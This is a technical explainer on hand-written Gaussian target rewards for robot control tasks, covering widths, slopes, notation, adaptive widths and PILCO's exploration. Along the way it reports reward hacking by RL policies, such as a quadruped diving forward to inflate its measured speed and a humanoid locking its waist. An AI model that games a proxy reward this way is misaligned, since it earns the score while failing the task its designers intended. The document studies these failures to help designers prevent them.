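# Hand-written reward functions for control tasks: Gaussian target-state rewards and the gap between intended and achieved behaviour

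## Rewards, policies and control tasks

An engineer who wants a robot to learn a task by trial and error has to supply a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot is doing many times a second. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) wanted a real four-legged robot to walk, so they rewarded it for forward speed. They found it diving at the floor, because a robot falling onto its head moves fast in the direction its head points.

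In control tasks such as walking or balancing, designers often write a *target reward*, which is highest when one measured quantity, such as torso height or forward speed, has a chosen value. Many use a *Gaussian target reward*, which falls off along a bell curve on either side of that value. Such a reward takes one line of code and often works, but sometimes the robot ends up hopping on one leg, vibrating or standing still. Explaining why requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

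### How a learner improves by trial

The *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, mainly the positions and velocities of the robot's parts. An *action* is the command the controller sends to the motors. Smith and colleagues gave their controller the robot's orientation, velocities, joint angles, foot contacts and previous action, and it output target angles for twelve joints twenty times a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns the controller's observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

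After each action the learner receives a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated four-legged robots in episodes of at most 20 seconds, and reset any robot that fell. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

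G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the learner as more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1. How many seconds ahead it looks also depends on how often it makes decisions. Rudin and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with fifty decisions a second, as did Bora (2026) for a simulated humanoid in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. At those settings, a reward one second away counts for about 0.61 of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 0.01. A robot that earns 1 at every step has a return of about 100, most of it from the next two seconds.

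The learner's job is to find a policy with a high expected return, and it does this in a loop. The current policy acts for a while, with some randomness in its choices so that it tries things it would not otherwise do, and the computer records the states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then estimates which actions led to higher returns and shifts the parameters a little, so that those actions become more likely in those states. In REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out, the shift after action aₜ in state sₜ is

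θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to that action, Gₜ for the return from that moment on, and α for a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return decides how far to go. A negative return pushes the other way.

Taken literally, this rule is awkward when rewards are never negative, as with a Gaussian target reward, because it pushes up the probability of every action the robot tries, only more strongly for the good ones. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy normally gets from that state, so that an action is made more likely only if it did better than usual.

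The amount of experience used in training varies widely. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps each, updated the policy, and repeated this 1,500 times. This produced about 147 million steps, or roughly 34 days of robot time, in about twenty minutes on their graphics card. Smith and colleagues trained one physical robot and updated the policy after every action. On flat ground, the robot at first shuffled slowly backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward, after ten it took large steps but lost its balance, and after fifteen it had learned a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

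The learner receives only the reward values, not the formula that produces them. Each update makes the behaviour that preceded high values more likely. If falling forwards happens to produce high values, the update reinforces it by the same mechanism that would reinforce a good step.

### Control tasks and what a designer can measure

In a control task, a controller must bring a physical system to some condition or keep it there over time. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated control tasks that researchers use as benchmarks. In one, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In another, it brings the tip of a two-link arm to a target. A humanoid has to stand, walk or run in three tasks that differ only in the desired speed (0, 1 or 10 m/s). In work by Rudin and colleagues, robots had to walk at a commanded speed and heading, which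 changed from episode to episode.

Video games come with a score, but a designer has to write the reward for a walking robot. A simulator tracks the position and velocity of every part, so the designer can use measurements such as torso height and forward speed. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, list the quantities that designers commonly use for four-legged robots: errors in horizontal speed and turning rate, vertical velocity, tilt, joint velocities, accelerations and torques, mechanical power, and the change from one action to the next. None of these quantities measures whether the robot walks properly, and no sensor does either, so the designer picks some of them, weights each one and usually adds them up. Ha and colleagues know of no general rules for the choice. Smith and colleagues used only a speed term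 and a small penalty on turning, while Rudin and colleagues used nine terms.

Even speed has to be measured carefully, as the diving robot showed. Smith and colleagues first measured forward speed along the robot's own body. If the body tips nose-down by an angle θ while it falls at speed v, the fall adds v sin θ to that measurement. At 30° and 2 m/s, this is 1 m/s of "forward" speed without any progress over the ground. They stopped the dive by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane. Outdoors, the robot also had to estimate its speed from its accelerometer and the motion of its legs, and the estimate was consistently too low. The robot still learned to walk, so a crude measurement can work. The first measurement failed because the robot could raise it by behaving badly.

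### The quadratic cost of control engineering

Control engineers had to put a number on good behaviour long before anyone trained a neural network to walk, and their standard choice was a quadratic cost. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The classical engineer, by contrast, starts from equations for how the system responds. Given a state x, a target x* and an action u, the cost at each time step is

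c = (x − x*)ᵀ Q (x − x*) + uᵀ R u

where Q and R are matrices of weights that the engineer chooses. For a single quantity with *error* e, meaning the difference between the measured value and its target, this is just qe² + ρu². The first part charges for distance from the target and the second for effort. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the engineer looks for the controller with the smallest total.

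To see what the weights do, suppose an action u reduces the error from e to e − u, and the controller minimises q(e − u)² + ρu². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = qe/(q + ρ). With equal weights, the best controller removes only half the error, because removing more would increase the effort term by more than it reduced the error term. The best action is also proportional to the error. Similarly, over many steps in a linear system, the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, which a computer can work out exactly. Recht calls this problem, the linear quadratic regulator, perhaps the simplest and best-studied in optimal control. Tassa and colleagues include a version of it in their suite, with a program that computes the optimal policy.

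Walking is nonlinear, with forces on the robot that change abruptly whenever a foot lands. The exact solution for linear systems is therefore unavailable, which removes much of the reason for choosing a quadratic. The quadratic is also unbounded. The penalty for an error of 1 m is a hundred times the penalty for 0.1 m, so a few bad falls can outweigh everything else in a batch of experience. Ha and colleagues report that designers commonly use bounded functions to keep training stable, either by clipping a term or by passing the error through an exponential such as exp(−ce²), which is the Gaussian target reward in different notation.

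The penalty for effort remained in use after the method changed. The Farama Foundation maintains a widely used library of simulated tasks that includes a planar two-legged walker. The walker's reward is a constant bonus for staying healthy, plus a reward for moving forward, minus an effort penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared actions.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A *sparse* reward is 1 when the robot has succeeded and 0 otherwise. In the pendulum task of Tassa and colleagues, the reward is 1 while the pole is within 30° of vertical. Such a reward is easy to write and describes the designer's goal quite directly. But the learner can only reinforce successes it reaches by chance, and on a hard task it may never reach one. A *shaped* reward also gives credit for partial progress.

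Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared sparse and shaped rewards on a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When the arm started with the brick already in its gripper, a sparse reward was enough. On the full task, the arm learned nothing from a sparse reward. With a reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding 0.125 for getting the fingers close to the brick made grasping much quicker to learn, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It did so only when Popov and colleagues added terms that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

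In the same experiments, shaping was not strictly necessary. When episodes began at random points along a successful run, the arm learned the task from the sparse reward alone within about a million steps. This approach needs a demonstrator or an earlier controller that can already do at least part of the task, which a designer often lacks. Each added shaping term can also introduce an error. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over because the formula for the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

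A Gaussian target reward is a shaped reward near its target, since a robot that is slightly off still receives most of the maximum. Far from the target, the reward is so small that it can be nearly as uninformative to a learner as a sparse reward.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the reward that the designer writes down and the learner optimises. The *true reward* measures what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Judging performance as poor requires a baseline, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the true reward of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a driving task. In what follows, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the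 true reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not optimising the true reward directly. Some goals are easy to detect but reached too rarely to learn from. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is one of these, so researchers commonly train on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs camped in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, are ones nobody can specify precisely. Walking properly is a goal of this second kind. A reward of 1 for crossing ten metres and 0 otherwise would still be a proxy, because a robot could earn it by rolling across.

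The true reward for a walking robot is usually not written down, so the designer has to watch the robot to judge a policy. Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation from a humanoid's reward, and the waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. This was not visible in the training log. Average reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases rather than 5.3%, so anyone choosing between the two policies by reward and falls would have kept the one with the twisted waist. The two reward totals are probably not quite comparable, because the corrected version had a term for the waist, and all of these results come from one robot and one line of training runs.

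Tassa and colleagues met this problem too when designing benchmark tasks. They found it surprisingly easy to write tasks that a learner could solve by quite different strategies than they expected, which they call "cheats". People cannot test these tasks by playing them, as they can with a video game, so Tassa and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until the physics was stable and they could no longer see anything to exploit.

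### The running example

One robot serves as the example from here on. It has a torso and two legs, and it is planar, meaning that it moves only forwards, backwards, up and down and cannot fall sideways. Both Tassa and colleagues and the Farama Foundation offer simulated robots of this kind; the Farama Foundation's walker starts each episode with its torso at about 1.25 m. The designer wants the robot to walk at an ordinary pace, and writes two terms, one for the torso height h in metres and one for the forward speed v in metres per second:

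height term = exp(−(h − 1.2)² / (2 · 0.2²))

speed term = exp(−(v − 1)² / 0.25)

Each term is 1 at its target and approaches 0 far from it. Its width, *w*, is the error at which it falls to about 0.61. For height, *w* is 0.2 m. The speed term has the form that Rudin and colleagues used for their four-legged robots, and setting 2*w*² equal to 0.25 gives a width of about 0.35 m/s. Rewards like these are still in everyday use. Bora's humanoid used a Gaussian term to track its commanded speed, and *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a jumping reward with a Gaussian centred on a height of 0.275 m.

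| What the robot does | Height term | Speed term |
|---|---|---|
| Walks, torso at 1.2 m, 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffles in a crouch, torso at 1.0 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Stands still, torso at 1.2 m | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Lies on the ground, torso at 0.2 m | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Hops on one leg, torso between 1.15 and 1.25 m, 1 m/s | 0.97 or more | 1.00 |

The designer still has to combine the two terms into one reward, and whether to add or multiply them matters a good deal. But with either choice, the rewards for the first and last rows would differ by at most about 3%, because neither formula refers to the legs.

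## The Gaussian target reward and the choice of its width

Both terms in the two-legged robot's reward have the same form,

r = exp(−e²/(2w²))

where e is the error and w the width. This is the bell curve of the normal distribution without the constant that makes the area under it 1, so the width changes only how quickly the reward falls, not its peak. Beyond an error of w it falls fast, to 0.14 at 2w, 0.011 at 3w and 0.0003 at 4w.

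A learner improves by comparing the rewards of slightly different behaviours, so the steepness of the curve matters more to it than the height. Differentiating, and ignoring the sign, gives

slope = (e/w²) · exp(−e²/(2w²))

The first factor grows with the error and the second shrinks. Their product is largest at e = w, where the slope is 0.61/w. It then drops to 0.27/w at 2w, 0.033/w at 3w and 0.0013/w at 4w. It also drops towards the target, to 0.10/w at a tenth of the width and to zero at the target itself. The slope is at least a tenth of its maximum only for errors between about 0.06w and 2.8w. (At e = w the curve also changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, which affects how a learner values uncertain outcomes.)

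For the robot's height term, with w = 0.2 m, that useful range runs from about 1 cm to 55 cm. A robot that straightens up from 1.0 m to 1.1 m gains 0.28 in reward at every time step. A robot on the floor that lifts its torso from 0.2 m to 0.3 m gains 0.00004, roughly 7,600 times less. Real rewards contain other terms, and almost any of them would outweigh this gain. If height were the only term, many algorithms would magnify the gain by rescaling their estimates of which actions did well.

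Suppose, for illustration, that each extra metre of torso height costs the robot 0.5 in effort penalties at every time step. Rising then pays only where the slope of the height term exceeds 0.5 per metre:

| Width | Reward with torso at 0.2 m | Torso heights from which rising pays | Height at which the robot stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | effectively 0 | above 1.04 m | 1.199 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.000004 | above 0.69 m | 1.18 m |
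| 1 m | 0.61 | any | 0.60 m |

The narrow curve produces an almost perfect posture, but only if the robot starts nearly upright. Below 1.04 m, rising adds more to the effort penalty than to the height reward. With the wide curve, the robot can rise from the floor, but it settles into a crouch at half the intended height. A torso 20 cm too low still receives a height reward of 0.98, so the gain from correcting the last 20 cm is too small to offset the added effort penalty.

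For a small error e and width w, the Gaussian is approximately 1 − e²/(2w²), so it acts as a quadratic penalty with coefficient 1/(2w²). Halving the width therefore has the same effect near the target as multiplying the term's weight by four. A designer who narrows the Gaussian to get more precision also increases that term's influence relative to the other reward terms.

### One curve, several notations

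Published rewards use the same curve with different constants, and σ alone has at least three meanings. The last column shows the width for a constant of 0.25.

| Formula | Width w | Width if the constant is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−e²/(2σ²)) | σ | 0.25 |
| exp(−e²/σ²) | 0.71σ | 0.18 |
| exp(−e²/σ) | √(σ/2) | 0.35 |
| exp(−c·e²) | 1/√(2c) | 1.41 |
| tolerance function, margin m, value 0.1 at the margin | 0.47m | 0.12 |

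All of these forms are in current use. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses exp(−e²/0.2) for walking speed, which has a width of 0.32 m/s. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the squared error by σ², with σ = 0.5 m/s, so its 0.5 gives the same curve as the 0.25 of Rudin and colleagues, with a width of 0.35 m/s. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) multiplies the squared error by the constant, so a larger number means a narrower curve. Its constants are 1 for the body's velocity, 2 for joint angles, and 4 for height and tilt, which correspond to widths of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35.

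The conversion also depends on whether the formula sums or averages the squared errors of the joints. If it sums them, the width applies to the total, so on a robot with 23 joints, a width of 0.5 rad lets each joint be off by only about 0.1 rad (6°) before the reward falls to about 0.6. If it averages them, each joint can be off by the full 0.5 rad.

The tolerance function comes from the DeepMind Control Suite. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes its three settings. The *bounds* set an interval of acceptable values, the *margin* is a distance outside that interval, and *value_at_margin* is the reward at that distance. The function returns 1 inside the interval and decreases smoothly outside it, unless the margin is zero, which makes the reward sparse. The designer also chooses the shape of the decrease from seven curves, including the Gaussian.

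The arithmetic is visible in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, an adaptation of the function for another library of simulated robot tasks. For a measurement at distance d outside the interval, with margin m and value v at the margin, the Gaussian version computes

r = exp(−½(s·d/m)²), with s = √(−2 ln v)

This simplifies to v raised to the power (d/m)². With the default v = 0.1, the reward is 0.1 at the margin and 0.0001 at twice the margin. Equating this with the standard formula gives w = m/√(−2 ln v), or about 0.47m at the default. To reproduce the running example's height term, a designer would set both bounds to 1.2 m and the margin to 0.43 m. Anyone who mistakes the margin for the width will get a curve less than half as wide as expected.

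Unlike a plain Gaussian, a reward with a target interval can be flat over a range of values. A designer who does not care whether the torso is at 1.15 m or 1.25 m can use those heights as the bounds, and one who only wants the torso high enough can set the upper bound to infinity.

Plotting the curve before using it can reveal errors in the formula. ManiSkill's "hyperbolic" option computes 1/(1 + exp(s·d/m)), which is 0.5 at the edge of the interval, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the measurement leaves the interval. At the margin it gives 0.048 instead of the requested 0.1. The scaling constant s in the code is correct for a different formula, 1/cosh(s·d/m), which starts at 1 and reaches 0.1 at the margin.

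### Other curves

The Gaussian is one of several shapes with a peak at the target. The table compares their slopes in units of 1/w, where u is the size of the error divided by w. The Gaussian, logistic, Lorentzian and quadratic curves are scaled to agree close to the target. The absolute and linear curves have a corner at the target, so no scaling would make them match the other four there.

| Curve | Formula | Bounded? | Slope at 0.1w | Slope at w | Slope at 4w |
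|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−u²/2) | yes | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.0013 |
| Logistic | 4/(2 + exp(√2·u) + exp(−√2·u)) | yes | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| Lorentzian | 1/(1 + u²/2) | yes | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.049 |
| Linear, cut off at 2w | max(0, 1 − u/2) | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Absolute | −u | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | −u²/2 | no | 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Of the curves that never reach zero, the Gaussian has the smallest slope far from the target. At 4w the logistic curve is about 15 times as steep as the Gaussian, and the Lorentzian about 37 times. At 10w the Lorentzian has a slope of 0.004/w, while the Gaussian's is less than 10⁻²⁰/w. A designer who expects the learner to start far from the target and wants a bounded reward has good reason to prefer the Lorentzian.

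The absolute and linear curves keep their slope close to the target, so removing the last centimetre of error raises the reward as much as removing any other. The remaining curves flatten there. At an error of a tenth of the width, the Gaussian is only 0.5% below its maximum. A flat peak suits a task where small errors are harmless or the sensor is noisy, but not one that needs precision.

Tassa and colleagues used several of these shapes in the original suite. Their running robot, the cheetah, gets a reward proportional to its forward speed up to 10 m/s. The swimmer gets a reward of 1 when its nose is inside the target, with a Lorentzian-like decrease outside. Only the linear quadratic regulator has a quadratic reward, and they left it out of the benchmark set because its rewards and actions are unbounded. All the other tasks have rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so every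 learning curve fits on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Unbounded costs can also make it worthwhile for a walking robot to fall and end the episode early.

### Does an exponential track better than a quadratic?

In 2023, a comparison on a simulated quadruped seemed to show a practical advantage for the exponential. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained robots with only three reward terms, for following a commanded velocity, saving torque and moving smoothly, and handled everything else as constraints. Their velocity term was a quadratic cost. It followed commands less accurately than an older set-up with twelve reward terms, which used an exponential. When they switched to the exponential, exp(−e²) for speed, the average tracking error fell from 0.498 to 0.367, close to the older set-up's 0.359. (The error combines squared errors in speed and turning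 rate.)

With equal coefficients, a quadratic cost and an exponential reward have nearly the same steepness near zero error, and the exponential is flatter at larger errors. The cost ke² has a slope of magnitude 2ke, and the reward k·exp(−e²) has a slope of magnitude 2ke·exp(−e²), which is 22% smaller at an error of 0.5 m/s and 98% smaller at 2 m/s. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the exponential having a steeper gradient than the quadratic near zero, which is not true when the coefficients are equal.

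However, Kim and colleagues changed the coefficients as well as the shape of the curve, raising the tracking coefficient from 10 to 200 and the torque coefficient from 0.005 to 0.03. For small errors, this made tracking 3.3 times as important relative to torque as it had been before. On that relative scale, the exponential was the steeper of the two curves up to about 1.1 m/s. The gradient near zero was therefore steeper in their experiment, but because of the coefficients. The robot's torque measure also rose by 19%, as one would expect if training had simply given more weight to tracking and less to effort.

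The exponential's shape may still have helped indirectly, by allowing a larger coefficient without letting a few large errors dominate training. With a coefficient of 200, a quadratic penalty for an error of 3 m/s would be 1,800, whereas the exponential can never reduce the reward by more than 200. Testing this would require a run that combines the quadratic with the larger coefficients, and the comparison does not include one.

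In one of their policies, He et al. used a Gaussian for speed and a squared error for turning rate, and they describe the squared error as softer near the command. It is softer there because of the weights rather than the shape. Near the target, their speed term behaves like a quadratic with coefficient 40, while the coefficient on turning rate is 0.5.

### Fixed widths and pairs of widths

The obvious way to choose a width is to match it to the error allowed in the finished robot. *HuMI* (2026) tests this on a humanoid that squats to pick something up. Its normal reward adapts the tolerance for the hands to the kind of motion in progress. When the tolerance was instead kept at its tightest, 1 cm and 5°, throughout, the robot became less stable during the squat. *HuMI* attributes this to constant pressure for precision, which made the policy neglect the rest of the body. This fits the formula,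 since a Gaussian 1 cm wide has a peak slope of 61 per metre, compared with 3 per metre for the running example's height term. But the test also fixed the term's weight at its maximum, so it does not isolate the effect of the tolerance.

A designer who needs both reach and precision can add a wide reward curve to a narrow one. He et al. did this for a quadruped that had to run to a goal up to 7.5 m away while avoiding obstacles. Near the end of the episode, they rewarded the robot for being close to the goal, using two Lorentzian curves of the form 1/(1 + (d/σ)²), where d is the distance to the goal. The wide curve (σ = 2 m) was meant to encourage exploration, and the narrow one (σ = 0.5 m) to make the robot stop at the goal.

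At 7.5 m from the goal, the wide curve gives 0.066 and the narrow one 0.004. At 25 cm, the wide curve gives 0.98, so the robot can gain little more from it by moving closer, while the narrow one gives 0.80. The Lorentzian shape matters at long range because a Gaussian that matched the wide curve near the goal would give less than 0.000001 at 7.5 m, and a step towards the goal would give almost the same reward as a step away.

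For the two-legged robot, the designer could average two Gaussians, one 0.5 m wide and the other 0.05 m wide. With the torso at 0.2 m, the slope would be 0.27 per metre instead of the original 0.0001, and near 1.2 m the narrow curve would still reward precision. But averaging halves each curve's weight. In the effort example, a slope of 0.27 per metre would not be enough to get the robot off the floor, so the designer would also have to raise the reward's weight.

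### Widths that change during training

A designer can also start with one wide curve and narrow it as the robot improves, instead of using two curves at once. The simplest method is a fixed schedule. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han et al., 2025) used one for a related limit while training a humanoid to imitate martial arts and dance. An episode ended if the robot strayed too far from the recorded motion, and the permitted deviation shrank by 0.0025% per update, from 1.5 to 0.3, which takes about 64,000 updates. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the robot's progress, so if it narrows the curve too fast, the robot ends up in the flat part.

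For the rewards themselves, Xie and colleagues made the width depend on the robot's current error. They write the reward as exp(−x/σ), where x is typically the squared error, so that σ = 2w². To find the best σ, they treat training as two nested problems. The learner chooses the error x that maximises

exp(−x/σ) + R(x)

where R stands for everything else that depends on the error, such as other rewards and the physics of the robot. The designer then chooses σ so that the learner's chosen x is as small as possible.

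At the learner's optimum, a small reduction in error gains exactly as much tracking reward as it loses elsewhere:

(1/σ) · exp(−x/σ) = R′(x)

To push the error down further, the designer wants the left side to be as large as possible. Its derivative with respect to σ is ((x − σ)/σ³) · exp(−x/σ), which is zero when σ = x. The best σ is therefore the squared error at which the learner settles. For a motion with many time steps, Xie and colleagues find that the best σ is the average of x over the motion. The width w should therefore be about 0.71 times the typical error.

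Their derivation has a gap because it assumes that R is linear. The function exp(−x/σ) curves upwards for every x, and still does when a straight line is added. The point where the slopes balance is therefore a minimum of the learner's objective, and no learner would settle there. The argument works if the penalty for reducing the error instead rises steeply as the error shrinks, as it might when the motors reach their limits. The rule σ = x then holds for a single error, although over many time steps the plain average generally becomes a weighted one. Without such a steep rise, a narrower curve can keep improving precision. In the effort example, a robot near 1.2 m always gets closer to the target when the width shrinks.

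A weaker but still useful result holds without any assumption about R. For an error of a given size x, the reward's slope in x is steepest when σ = x. If the curve is much wider, the reward is near 1 whatever the robot does, and if it is much narrower, the reward is near 0.

The rule cannot be applied directly, because the final error depends on σ and σ depends on the final error. Xie and colleagues therefore keep a running average x̂ of the current error and update

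σ ← min(σ, x̂)

starting from a large value. As the robot improves, the curve narrows around its new error, and it never widens again. For body position, the initial σ of 0.015 corresponds to a width of about 9 cm, and by the end of training the width was between 2 and 3.5 cm, depending on the motion.

Xie and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with four fixed sets of widths on four motions, each with three random seeds. Each set contains nine widths for different quantities; the column headings give the width for body position. The entries are average position errors in millimetres.

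| Motion | Adaptive | Fixed, 8.7 cm | Fixed, 5.0 cm | Fixed, 3.2 cm | Fixed, 1.2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jab punches | **44** | 64 | 51 | 46 | 49 |
| Charleston dance | 95 | 119 | **84** | 87 | 359 |
| Roundhouse kick | **53** | 77 | 63 | 55 | 70 |
| Bruce Lee's pose | 196 | 239 | 470 | 251 | **158** |

The adaptive rule had the lowest error on two of the four motions and never did badly, whereas the narrowest set was the best on one motion but had more than four times the lowest error on another. The 3.2 cm set came within 5% of the best result on three motions, but Xie and colleagues chose the two narrowest sets to resemble the extremes that the adaptive rule had reached. A designer without the rule would have had to find them by trial and error. On Bruce Lee's pose, the adaptive rule stopped at a position width of about 3.5 cm and the 1.2 cm set did better, which counts against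 the theory.

### Extensions since 2025

Pan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Agility Meets Stability*, extended the method from one motion per policy to a single policy trained on more than 18,000 motions, from running to balancing on one leg. A width that suits a slow balance pose may be far too narrow for a sprint, so they keep a separate σ for each motion and body part. They also let it widen again:

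σ ← (1 − α)σ + α·(current error)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If the width has become too narrow for a motion, it can recover, which the rule of Xie and colleagues does not allow. Without the adaptive widths, the average position error was 79.8 mm, and with them it was 54.1 mm. The share of motions completed hardly changed (99.6% and 99.8%), so the gain was in precision. The size of that gain depends partly on how well the fixed width in the comparison was chosen, and the results of Xie and colleagues show how much that can matter.

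Once the width σ adapts to the error, the training reward no longer shows whether the robot is improving. A robot with a typical error earns about exp(−1) = 0.37 from each term, whether that error is 10 cm or 1 cm, so the designer has to look at the errors themselves.

Another approach keeps the width fixed and changes the weight. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses fixed Gaussian terms, with a width of 0.28 rad for body orientation, but multiplies the main tracking terms by a factor that falls when the recorded motion is badly balanced. It measures balance by the horizontal distance between the recorded body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure under its feet. The lower weight leaves the robot freer to depart from the recording to stay upright. It reduces the reward lost for departures of any size, whereas a wider curve would do so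 only up to a certain size.

Designers also mix shapes within one reward. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* combines an exponential speed term, with a weight of 2.5, with quadratic penalties of 20 times the squared height error and 10 times the squared pitch error. Near the target, the height penalty acts like a Gaussian of weight 1 and width 0.16 m. The penalty is 0.8 for an error of 20 cm but 20 for an error of 1 m, which is eight times the maximum of the speed term. This combination makes sense for a walking robot. A new speed command can create a large error that the policy did not cause, and a bounded term keeps that error from dominating the reward. A large height error usually means that the robot is collapsing, and the quadratic penalty keeps getting steeper as that error grows, whereas a Gaussian would flatten out.

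## What the shape of the curve makes a learner prefer

A learner maximises its return averaged over the possible outcomes of an action and the moments of an episode, so its behaviour depends on the whole bell curve, not just the position of the peak. The shape of the curve can therefore give the learner preferences that the designer did not intend. The figures below for the two-legged robot are calculated from the reward formula and are not experimental results.

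### Gambling far from the target

Suppose the robot has slumped until its torso is at 0.6 m, half the intended height of 1.2 m. Staying there earns a height reward of 0.011 at every time step. The robot could instead push itself upwards, with an even chance of reaching 1.0 m or collapsing to 0.2 m. The average height is still 0.6 m, but the average reward is 0.30, because reaching 1.0 m earns 0.61 and collapsing loses only 0.011. A quadratic penalty would favour staying put, since the squared error is 0.36 at 0.6 m and averages 0.52 for the gamble. Near the target, the Gaussian also favours staying put. A robot at 1.2 m earns 1, while one with an even chance of ending up at 1.0 m or 1.4 m earns 0.61.

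For a general rule, suppose that the error follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, called the spread here. The average of the Gaussian reward over this distribution is

R = w/√(w² + s²) · exp(−m²/(2(w² + s²)))

This is another bell curve in m, lower than the original and with a larger width of √(w² + s²). The lower peak makes uncertainty costly near the target, and the larger width makes it valuable far away. Writing V for w² + s² and differentiating gives

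∂R/∂m = −(m/V) · R

∂R/∂(s²) = ((m² − V)/(2V²)) · R

The second derivative is positive exactly when m² is greater than w² + s², where m is the mean error, w is the width and s is the spread. If the mean error is less than one width, any spread lowers the expected reward. If it is more than one width, increasing the spread raises the expected reward until s² reaches m² − w². The table gives the expected reward for several combinations.

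| Mean error | No spread | Spread w | Spread 2w | Spread 3w | Best spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 | none |
| w | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | none |
| 2w | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.7w |
| 3w | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2.8w |

### Exploration without an exploration bonus

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) makes deliberate use of this property in a method that learns a policy from a model of the physical system. The method starts with random actions and fits the model to the recorded data. It then adjusts the policy until the model predicts a low total cost, runs the new policy on the real system, adds the new data and repeats. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation, with a larger standard deviation where data are scarce.

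The cost at each time step is 1 minus a Gaussian of the distance to the target. Deisenroth and Rasmussen describe it as a smooth approximation of a cost that is 0 in a target area and 1 everywhere else. PILCO approximates each predicted state by a normal distribution, so it can calculate the expected cost and its derivatives without sampling. In one dimension, the expected cost is 1 − R, with R as above.

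*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) explains how a cost of this shape leads to exploration without a separate bonus for trying new things. Early in training, the model predicts states far from the target. A policy that leads somewhere unfamiliar has a wide predicted distribution, part of which reaches the target, so its expected cost is lower than that of a policy that leads somewhere familiar but far from the target. Running it on the real system produces new data that reduce the uncertainty. Once the predictions are close to the target, uncertainty raises the expected cost, so the learner favours policies whose outcomes the model can predict more precisely.

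*Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Processes* (Deisenroth, 2010) gives an example from a simulated cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. After the first round of learning, the model predicted that the pole would swing through, and its predictions for the angle then spread over the whole circle. Some of those angles were near upright, so the expected cost settled at about 0.8 instead of 1. Uncertainty about the pole's position had given the policy about a fifth of the maximum reward.

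Uncertainty also gives the learner a slope to follow. In that task, the tip of the hanging pole starts 1.2 m from its target, which is 4.8 times the cost's width of 0.25 m. By the first derivative above, a spread of 0.5 m makes the expected reward about 900 times as steep there as it would be with no spread.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested PILCO with the model's uncertainty ignored, and success on the cart and pole fell from 94.5% to 0%. They attribute this to essentially arbitrary predictions far from the target, where the gradient vanishes. The test does not isolate the role of the bell curve, because an overconfident model can mislead a learner under any cost function. But Deisenroth found that adding constant noise to the predictions was enough to restore learning, though it was slower, as one would expect if the learner needed the spread in the predictions.

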